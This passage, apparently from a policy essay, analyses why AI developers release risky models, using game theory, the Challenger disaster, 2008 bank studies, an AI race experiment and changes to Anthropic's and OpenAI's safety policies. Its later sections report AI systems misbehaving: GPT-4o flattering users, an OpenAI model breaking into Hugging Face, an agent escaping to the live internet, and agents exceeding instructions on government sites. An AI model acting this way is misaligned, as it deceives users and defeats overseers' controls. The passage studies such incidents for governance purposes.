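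American law may allow some agreements between AI developers. Gan points to a statute on cooperative research under which courts judge qualifying joint ventures and work on standards by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement on safety tests or the pace of research is easier to defend under that rule than one on prices. But customers lose something when better AI models arrive later, and Gan's model can't show that an exemption would be harmless, because it doesn't include prices or demand.

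Companies could reduce the problem by not dealing with each other directly. Alaga and Schuett think that a third party, such as a shared auditor, could avoid some of the concerns by notifying developers of a failed test. Pachocki's idea, as Kaplan describes it, is for each developer to adopt the common limits individually, which may also be safer than a signed agreement. Under both arrangements, however, each company could drop its promise on its own. A law requiring everyone to pause avoids most of the problem, since each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals.

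### Rivals beyond the law's reach

An American penalty can't make a Chinese developer wait. The effect of a law that binds only one side depends on the game. If a foreign developer's payoffs match the original example, it gets −5 by releasing while the law holds its rival back, so it prefers to wait too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same law lets it get 5 instead of −10. The law would still make a disaster less likely, but it would also give the foreign developer the lead.

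Amodei proposes slowing down from a position of strength, with the United States seeking safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls on advanced technology. If the controls preserve a lead, American companies can slow down and lose part of it without falling behind. But the controls may also make China less willing to cooperate, and China would have little reason to match a slowdown that it sees as a way for the United States to stay ahead.

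No court has authority over both countries, so they would have to rely on conditional promises and the ability to check them. Amodei acknowledges that verifying compliance would be hard. A hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei credits the White House with establishing, addresses a smaller part of the problem. It lets each side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for a sign of racing, so neither is as likely to abandon its promise over a false alarm.

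### Regulators who make the same mistakes

A regulator with the power to refuse permission can correct a developer's misjudgment, provided it doesn't misjudge the risk in the same way. If a developer has a 16% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and an equally fallible regulator errs independently, the chance that both clear it is about 2.5%. If the regulator instead relies on the developer's tests and arguments and so repeats its errors, the chance stays at 16%.

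Shared optimism can also change what a regulator wants. Suppose the regulator ignores what developers win from each other and weighs a release's benefit to the public, say 5, against the expected loss. At a risk of 10%, the release is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and the regulator wants to prevent it. At a perceived risk of 3%, the release seems to be worth 5 − 3 = 2. A regulator that shares the developers' error would therefore see no reason to impose a penalty, even though it would know exactly how large a penalty would stop them.

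Governments can also have an incentive to race. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and that on the day of the accord he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. An official who sees the danger clearly may still approve a model because a delay would help China. This is the same race incentive that the diagnosis attributes to companies, but between countries. Regulators can also be too strict. Han and colleagues found that blanket punishment did harm in low-risk races.

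Outsiders can catch either kind of error only if they can see the rules. The administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential on 9 September 2026, when a group of policy advocates urged Trump to publish it in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Secrecy also makes a joint rule much less useful to developers in an assurance game, because a company that doesn't know what the government requires of its rival has no more reason to expect the rival to wait than it would without the rule.

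## How behavior could tell the explanations apart

The right remedy for a hasty release depends on its cause. A fine that deters a developer that sees the risk correctly may be too small for one that underestimates it, unless an audit corrects the estimate first. Asking developers why they release does little to identify the cause, because managers can say that rivals left them no choice whether or not they judge the risk correctly. Their behavior may be better evidence.

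The table gives the conduct one would expect under each explanation. These are tendencies, and one developer can fit several columns.

| | Pressure degrades judgment | Clear-sighted racing | Marginal-risk argument | Motivated belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do its risk estimates fall as a launch nears? | Yes, and they recover afterwards | No | No | They fall as the payoff grows, with or without a deadline |
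| Does it slow when rivals slow? | Only if that relieves the pressure | Yes in an assurance game, no in a prisoner's dilemma | Yes, once rivals pose little danger | Perhaps, since caution elsewhere makes bad news easier to accept |
| What does it do with a clear lead? | Rushes if investors or a launch date still press | Spends some of the lead on safety | Slows down | Presses on, because the prize looks close |
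| Does it back rules that bind everyone? | When calm, but less so near a launch | Yes, if joint restraint would leave it better off | Yes | Rarely, because it sees little danger |
| Does it later call the release a mistake? | Yes, even if nothing went wrong | No, though it may regret the race | Only if it learns that rivals would have held back | Not while it still profits |
| What does it cite when it relaxes its own rule? | Its reassessment of the danger | Rivals' conduct | Rivals' carelessness | Its reassessment, or whatever else permits release |

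The two main diagnoses differ most sharply on whether a developer would later regret its release. In the two-developer example, a developer that misread the risk and released while its rival waited would see, once the pressure was off, that it should have waited too. A developer that judged the risk correctly and released because its rival did would make the same choice again.

### What could mimic each sign

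Honest testing can lower a developer's risk estimate, so a fall alone doesn't show that the developer's judgment is biased. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a test detects the capability 80% of the time when it is present and never gives a false positive. The test will be positive in 8% of cases, raising the estimate to 100%, and negative in the other 92%, lowering it to about 2%. Even an unbiased developer's estimate would therefore usually fall. Since models that test positive don't launch, an outsider who looks only at released models would see only falling estimates.

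The average over all models, including the shelved ones, should stay at 10%. If it falls, either the late estimates are too low or the early ones were too high, perhaps out of caution. A developer with sound judgment can also report a lower estimate than it believes so that its board will approve a release. Comparing the developer's estimates with those of people who see the same evidence but have no stake in the launch would help.

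Two developers can slow down at the same time without responding to each other, for example because of a chip shortage or an alarming discovery. A rival's delay also relieves some of the pressure on a developer, so one whose judgment had suffered might slow down too. If pressure had distorted its judgment, its risk estimate should rise when the rival delays, whereas a developer with sound judgment would change its plans but not its estimate.

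Clear leads are rare, and a developer that has one may not know it, or may claim that rivals are close behind to justify continuing. If it slows down, the reason may be technical problems. If it rushes, it may still have judged the risk correctly, because when a disaster would mostly harm outsiders, releasing can benefit the developer even if its rival is sure to wait.

A developer risks little by supporting common rules that are unlikely to pass, and it can profit from supporting rules that hurt its rivals more. A compliance bill of $50 million a year would barely affect a company with tens of billions in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Support for a rule that would have blocked the developer's own last release is better evidence that it wants joint restraint. Opposition is also ambiguous, because a developer that wants joint restraint may still oppose a law that leaves foreign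 rivals unrestricted.

After a disaster, almost anyone will call the release a mistake, even if it was a reasonable bet at the time. But fear of lawsuits can keep a company from admitting an error it recognizes. It would be much more informative if a company admitted that a release was a mistake even though it went well, but few companies have any reason to do so.

The wording of escape clauses shows only what the drafters expected to need, so the clause a developer actually uses is more informative. Even then, people who want to release can convince themselves that either excuse applies.

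The strength of a behavior as evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than the other. Suppose an observer initially considers impaired judgment and clear-sighted racing equally likely. If 80% of clear-sighted racers would back common rules, compared with 60% of developers with impaired judgment, seeing a developer back them should raise the probability of clear-sighted racing only to 57%. If 60% of developers with impaired judgment would call a harmless release a mistake, but only 10% of clear-sighted racers would, one such admission should raise the probability of impaired judgment from 50% to 86%. Nobody has measured these percentages for AI developers, but researchers have tried to separate similar explanations in other settings.

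### The Challenger launch

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA already knew the seals had problems. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had added a heat-resistant putty, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely. Engineers warned about low temperatures before the 1986 launch but did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

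The official inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster described production pressure, rule violations and a cover-up. The sociologist Diane Vaughan writes that these findings suggested that managers had calculated amorally, an explanation close to the race-incentive diagnosis. She expected to agree. She had been looking for an organization that broke its own rules, and she told Columbia Magazine that *Challenger* "appeared to be a typical case of misconduct".

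NASA's files can help distinguish the two explanations. If managers knowingly gambled to keep the schedule, the files should show that they broke safety rules. If they had come to see the damage as normal, the files should show that they followed the rules and recorded the risk as acceptable. Vaughan read about 5,000 pages of hearing transcripts, as well as the technical appendices, and went to the National Archives for the documents behind the inquiry's report. She told Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that about halfway through a year of this work, she realized she "had made a tremendous mistake" in misreading actions that looked like violations. In her 1996 book, she concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake, not misconduct.

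Critics reply that NASA chose a risky design when less risky ones existed and kept flying despite strong signs of danger from earlier flights, so calling the risk acceptable was itself a bad decision. This is mostly an argument about blame, since people can be sincere and still be at fault, but it also bears on the evidence. Managers who knew they were gambling might have kept their paperwork in order too, so Vaughan's findings are stronger evidence against deliberate rule-breaking than against a knowing decision to accept the risk.

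Vaughan's account also includes a possible role for incentives. She thinks production pressure helps make deviations from safety rules seem normal, so the launch schedule may have affected the decision by changing what managers believed. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she uses the case to question regulation that relies on punishment, because such regulation assumes that people weigh the consequences before they break a rule. The threat of a penalty does little to deter managers who think they are complying.

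### What bankers did with their own money

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. If the managers doing this knew that house prices were about to collapse, they were gambling with other people's money. To test whether they knew, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied the managers' decisions about their own homes, which they had every reason to get right and in which their jobs did not reward optimism.

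They took 400 mid-level managers in the business from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to trace the homes the managers bought and sold from 2000 to 2010. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who worked for similar firms but did not cover homebuilders, and for 400 lawyers outside real estate. Managers who foresaw a crash should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more.

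The managers did neither. In 2005, those who already owned a home bought a second one or moved to a more expensive one at a rate of 12 per 100, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. They were also less likely to sell a home without replacing it, at 2.4 per 100 compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. The gap in purchases was smaller in 2004 and 2006. By the end of 2010, trading had cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it had cost the analysts, compared with keeping the homes they owned in 2000. Managers who sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those who invested in them, the opposite of what one would expect if the sellers had known the assets were bad.

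Bonuses could explain some of the buying. The managers' average income at the time of purchase rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the analysts. But people who knew the boom was ending would have treated the extra income as temporary and bought homes that were cheaper relative to their income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of this, although their income data were noisy.

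The study measures beliefs about house prices in general, but managers could have expected prices to keep rising and still known that the particular loans they were selling were bad. Emails that surfaced in lawsuits show people in the business calling their own products garbage. The researchers also couldn't see whether the managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing stocks.

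A bigger limitation is that the tests can't show why the managers missed the bubble. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed pay may have distorted the managers' beliefs. The results count against the idea that the managers saw the risk of a housing crash and gambled anyway, but they fit motivated belief, pressure and honest error equally well. In a 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues reported that real estate lawyers had done better with their homes than the managers, which hints that it was possible to see the danger.

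Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, asked a similar question about chief executives. If poor incentives caused the crisis, banks whose chief executives had less to lose from a fall in the share price should have done worse. They tested this on 95 American banks by comparing each chief executive's holdings at the end of 2006 with the bank's performance in 2007 and 2008.

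Instead, banks whose chief executives had larger stakes tended to have lower returns. A stake one standard deviation larger, meaning the chief executive gained or lost nearly five times as much money for each 1% move in the share price, was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. Larger cash bonuses and stock options were not associated with worse results after adjusting for other differences between banks.

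More than three quarters of the chief executives also reported no share sales, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no disclosed hedges. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million and the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives took risks they thought were good for shareholders and did not expect the outcome.

In *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, Bhagat and Bolton (2011) discuss the view, which some still hold, that pay led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at long-term shareholders' expense. According to a study of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers that they quote, this possibility "should not be dismissed but rather taken seriously". Executives' large losses in the crisis don't rule it out, because counting from the end of 2006 leaves out whatever they had earned earlier. For example, an executive who made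 50 from a risky strategy before the crash and lost 30 in it would still be 20 ahead.

Holding shares is also a poor measure of how much risk someone sees. Suppose a strategy has a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 100. It gains 8 on average (18 − 10), so a chief executive who knows the odds exactly would keep the shares and still lose heavily one time in ten. The evidence shows that the chief executives did not expect a crash, but it does not show that they underestimated the chance of one. The study also measures how closely their interests matched those of shareholders, who do not bear all the losses when a bank fails. Closely aligned executives could have taken more risk because creditors and taxpayers would bear the rest.

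### An AI race in which players knew the odds

An experimenter who tells people what the risk is doesn't have to infer what they believed about it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people completed an online game in pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

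The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Players knew all of this because the instructions gave the exact formula, the screen showed their own risk in every round, and they had to pass a comprehension test before playing. Twenty-seven people failed the test five times and did not take part.

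The table shows what players could expect to earn, in points, if each stuck to one choice for a race of average length.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, racing is best for both players. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form an assurance game. They would form a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13% and 52%, and none of the groups had a risk in that range.

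But players could also mix their choices. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the race by half a step. When the maximum risk is 60%, that one move carries a risk of only 6.7%, and the player can expect about 103 points instead of 59. Someone who understood the game perfectly therefore had good reason to play Unsafe at least once.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. A player's willingness to take risks in a separate gamble also did not predict Unsafe choices.

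The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's next move. When the two players were about level and the player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This is how a clear-sighted player in an assurance game should respond to a rival who races. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

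The effect of falling behind is much less certain, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048), but this effect was not significant without an adjustment for the player's first move (p = 0.11). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the effect reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

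The rules also make such an effect hard to interpret. Only winners face the setback, so a player who is behind and expects to stay there can collect the higher Unsafe payments at no risk. Real developers don't have that option when a disaster would hurt everyone. The researchers examined the effects of position and the rival's moves after their main predictions had failed, and they acknowledge that these results can't establish causes.

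The experiment shows that people will race even when told exactly how dangerous it is, so a race doesn't require misperceiving the risk. It provides no evidence that real developers perceive the risk correctly, because they have to estimate a number that the players were given. It also doesn't rule out other mistakes. Players behaved the same at 60% and 90% risk, although two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 27 points at 60% and 7 at 90%. Some players may have known the risk without working out what it meant for their earnings.

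A follow-up with language models gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 685 questions about the same game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The human players had also passed a test, but it is unclear how many of them could have calculated expected payoffs. When the researchers showed the model the immediate payoff and risk of each move, it chose Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%, although the margins of error overlap.

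Pham and colleagues also had seven other models play the two-player game and compared them with the humans over the first five rounds. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost the same as the humans' 56%. The other six ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

GPT-5.4-nano and the humans chose Unsafe at similar rates, but apparently for different reasons. In a statistical model that predicted each move, the rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight for humans, while no single factor stood out for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe only 22% of the time, but it resembled the humans in this respect, with 51% of the weight on the rival's previous move. Similarly, counting an AI developer's risky releases would show how often it takes risks, but one would need to know the order of events to learn what it was responding to.

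### Records that could serve for AI developers

The table lists records at AI developers that could play the part of the evidence in these studies.

| Earlier evidence | Counterpart at an AI developer | What it could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NASA's internal documents | Safety committee minutes, drafts of risk reports, test logs and written objections | Whether staff saw a danger and went ahead, or explained it away |
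| Managers' home purchases | Private forecasts by staff, with rewards for accuracy | Whether people believe the company's official estimates |
| Chief executives' share trades | Executives' share sales and hedges | Whether they expect the company to suffer |
| Players' moves after a rival's move | Dated launch plans, set beside rivals' announcements and delays | Whether plans change while risk estimates stay the same |

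Dated risk estimates would be the most useful addition. The same staff could record an estimate several months before a launch, in the final week, and again some months later, for shelved models as well as released ones. If pressure lowers estimates by 7 points, and they otherwise vary by about 5 points from launch to launch, four launches would probably be enough to detect the effect. Detecting a 2-point shift would take about 50 major launches, far more than a developer has in several years.

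To help test the marginal-risk argument, staff could also estimate the risk from rivals' models using the same evidence that outsiders see. If every company's staff rate their own model as the safest, most of them must be wrong.

Home purchases worked as evidence because a crash would cost the owners money. AI catastrophe has no good equivalent, since nobody could collect an insurance payout after human extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has reason to value retirement savings only about a tenth less, which would be very hard to detect in how much they save. Researchers would have to ask staff to forecast smaller events that can be settled quickly, such as whether outside testers will find a dangerous capability within three months of a release. Keeping the forecasts anonymous and offering a prize for accuracy would give staff a reason to report what they believe.

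Outsiders can study insiders' share trades only at developers with listed shares, where American rules require senior insiders to disclose their sales and hedges. But insiders sell for many reasons, such as diversifying their savings or giving money away, and they often can't sell for months after a listing. A fair test would compare their trades with those of executives at other newly listed technology companies.

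Lobbying disclosures and proposed amendments are better evidence of a company's support for common rules than its public statements, because they show which parts of a bill it tried to change. A developer's changes to its own policy could also be compared with its launch calendar. An amendment made on the grounds that a test was too strict looks more like impaired or motivated judgment if a model is awaiting release than if no model is near the threshold.

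Outsiders usually get such records only after something has gone badly wrong. Vaughan could read NASA's files because a presidential commission had investigated the deaths of seven people, and the bankers' emails came out in lawsuits. Evaluators working inside AI companies could preserve the equivalent records beforehand and keep them sealed for a few years. But staff who know outsiders will read the minutes may have their frank discussions elsewhere, so the most reliable records are probably those the company needs for its own work, such as test logs and launch calendars.

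## What AI developers did when restraint became costly

Outsiders without access to an AI developer's test logs or launch calendar can still compare successive versions of its published rules and look at what it did when waiting put it at a disadvantage.

### Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for a model's danger level. Scaling covered any increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic expected the requirements of the next level, ASL-3, to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

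This version almost never let Anthropic cite its rivals as a reason to loosen its rules. A model's level depended on how much danger it added to what already existed, so Anthropic could lower the level if, for example, defenses against biological attacks improved. But a footnote excluded other companies' language models from the existing danger, because counting them could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, AI would have to be useful for defense, and Anthropic would consult governments first.

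Anthropic greatly widened the escape clause in October 2024, as Williams and Freund point out. The wider wording, which appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), would allow the company to lower its safeguards if another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that seriously endangered the world. An ordinary competitor could now meet this condition. In return, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

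In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, saying that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Two promises to delay remained, both for highly capable models. The first applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", and the delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all of its close competitors are careful.

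Some readers took this to mean that Anthropic would not pause in any other case. In April the company added a note that it was still free to pause in other cases. In the latest version, from July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where neither promise applies.

| Version | If Anthropic's protections are not ready | If a rival lacks protections |
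| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause scaling or delay deployment | No loosening, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Use equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete it; pause training of equally capable or stronger models until security is adequate | May lower its safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general commitment to pause | No promise to delay, unless Anthropic has a clear lead |
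| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0, but would "strongly consider" pausing | As in 3.0 |

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that the policy always stated that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That is true from October 2024 onward but hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, in which Anthropic rejected its rivals' models as an excuse and made an exception only for a reckless bad actor. People who read the original commitment as nearly binding were not misreading it, although Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the document.

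The reason Anthropic gave in 2026 was about what careless rivals would do, which matches the marginal-risk argument. But by its own account no such situation had yet arisen, so it was acting on a forecast about its rivals. The prospect of a long pause explains the timing at least as well. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the next level's security requirements in time without a very long pause. The old escape clause would have applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, so Anthropic would have had to stop alone if every rival had stayed below the thresholds.

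The year of preparation suggests that the decision wasn't hurried, but it isn't evidence against motivated belief, because the incentive to find the old rule unwise lasted the whole time. Anthropic may also have made a pause more expensive for itself. In 2023 it promised to plan its finances around a possible pause, but by October 2026 it had $500 billion in deals for computing power, by Calvin's count. If Anthropic owes much of that money whether or not it trains new models, a long pause would be far harder to afford.

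### Amendments shortly before a launch

Some smaller amendments came when a model was close to release, so they help distinguish between the explanations. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now also excluded theft by any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections switched on.

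Anthropic's explanation was sensible. The weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. But this argument doesn't seem to depend on anything the company learned from testing Opus 4, so it could have been made when Anthropic wrote the standard in October 2024. Karnofsky has since said that stopping such insiders was unrealistic in the time available. The amendment, made just before the rule took effect, therefore changed the rule to match what Anthropic could achieve. Pressure could explain this, but it could also be that staff noticed the requirement was badly drafted only when they tried to meet it.

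Seven weeks before that launch, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels. The same update also tightened its rules by adding a threshold for weapons development.

A review in October 2024 found several small breaches of Anthropic's first policy. The company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, but it judged the effect on safety minimal. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Admitting these lapses did the company little harm, and no launch seems to have depended on them, so they are weak evidence of how it behaves when the stakes are high.

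The July 2026 revision may matter more, because it affects when Anthropic would have to keep its promises to delay. Part of the threshold had been a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but other sources of progress declined, so that the overall pace stayed the same, Anthropic would not consider this part of the threshold crossed, since the trend might continue without accelerating. A model that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost would still count. The reasoning is defensible, but it would leave Anthropic free of its promises for longer if other sources of progress declined.

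### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added its escape clause in April 2025, when it revised its *Preparedness Framework*. The clause is stricter than the one Anthropic had at the time. OpenAI needs a confirmed case to use its clause, whereas Anthropic could use its own if a rival was only on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, which prevents it from copying the most careless developer but could still leave it only slightly safer. Anthropic's clause didn't include this requirement, but it did require the company to argue for regulation.

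The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the company more discretion than either. It presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that the company's own adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols. To hold back, Google DeepMind doesn't have to show that a particular rival has done anything dangerous, or announce that it is relaxing a rule. A rival in an assurance game would learn little from this about whether Google DeepMind would wait.

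These clauses show that all three companies expected competition to make restraint harder, which fits both the race-incentive diagnosis and the marginal-risk argument. They don't show that competition caused any particular release. For example, OpenAI published its clause a day before releasing its o3 model, but it didn't need the clause because it rated o3 below the level at which the relevant safeguards were required.

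### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users who tried the update beforehand had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

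OpenAI overruled people who had noticed a problem, much as managers did before the disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied. But it did not attribute its decision to a deadline or a rival, so the idea that it acted under pressure is an assumption. Its admission is also weak evidence, because it came after many users had complained publicly.

An invented example shows why the users' approval should not have counted for much. Suppose one update in ten makes the model too flattering. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of those updates and 20% of the others, so their unease about an update raises the probability that it is too flattering from 10% to 25%. Users like 90% of the sound updates, but also 80% of the flattering ones, because people enjoy flattery. Their approval then lowers the probability only to about 23%.

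A team under no pressure could also have made this mistake, by trusting numbers more than testers' impressions. But OpenAI gave the most weight to whether users liked the product, which is also what the company profits from, and that is consistent with motivated belief. In response, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch even when users like the model. Such a rule could help if the people deciding had undervalued their testers' impressions, whether or not pressure contributed.

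### Days instead of months for safety tests

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's latest models for dangers. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, and one recalled that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. People familiar with the process blamed competition for the change. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said it had done so "in a relatively short time".

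In this case people close to the tests did report pressure, although most spoke anonymously. There is much less evidence about how the pressure affected anyone's judgment. Managers may have known that short tests miss things and accepted the extra risk to keep up with rivals, as the race-incentive diagnosis predicts. Or they may have misjudged the risk by treating a clean result after a few days of testing as if it had come after six months.

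Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability, and that testers have a 2% chance of finding it on each day of testing if it is there. If they find nothing, the probability that the model has it is still about 9% after five days, but only about 0.3% after 180 days. Managers who treated the five-day result like the 180-day result would underestimate the risk by a factor of about thirty. We can't tell from OpenAI's published estimates whether degraded judgment or race incentives is the right explanation unless the estimates also show how much confidence the company lost by testing for less time.

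### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI showed restraint in August 2026 because Astra might be rated Critical and because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused for about two weeks the reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for deployment, and put its largest frontier training run on hold.

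OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, and added that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". This is the clearest admission of misjudged risk in these cases, but he did not say that a deadline or the prospect of revenue caused the error. The company may simply have been wrong about a new kind of system. The admission therefore supports the view that developers misjudge risk, but it does not show that pressure makes them do it.

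OpenAI now requires constant monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power those runs need. If the total stays fixed, a sixth of it goes to monitoring (0.2 ÷ 1.2). Over a year of continuous training, that is about two months' worth of computing, so the permanent safeguard could reduce OpenAI's training considerably more than the two-week pause did.

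A written rule clearly played a part in the decision about Astra, but OpenAI applied it soon after a notorious attack. Nobody can tell whether the company would have interpreted uncertain test results as cautiously without the attack.

The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet and a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use with tools.

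No capability threshold required the pause. OpenAI explained that its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The incident exposed a gap in its network controls. A safety case can therefore work like an if-then commitment, with a failed assumption as the trigger. This leaves less room for argument than a rule about how dangerous a model has become, because the agent either reached the internet or did not. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on the framework, so the pause came before the formal rule.

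OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The broader pause may have lasted only five or six days. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company decided on it hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents gathered freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

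By then, OpenAI was also under public pressure to be careful. Condon describes calls from lawmakers and technology experts for developers to slow down. President Trump, however, told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Pausing could have protected OpenAI's reputation and made strict new laws less likely, even if its leaders' view of the danger had not changed.

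The two-developer example shows how an incident could lead a company to stop alone. A developer that waits while its rival releases loses 12, so one that puts its own risk above 12% waits whatever the rival does. An incident that raised its estimate to 13% would therefore stop it without any agreement, as would one that made a disaster look worse or waiting look less damaging. OpenAI's pauses are consistent with all of these possibilities, but less so with a race in which nothing a developer learns about its own model can change its plans.

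OpenAI still presents incentives as part of the problem. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers and for government measures that "shift incentives". OpenAI also said that its pause of training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's November proposal. A company asking for rules that would also bind its rivals has reason to emphasize such harm, but the claim is plausible.

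### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

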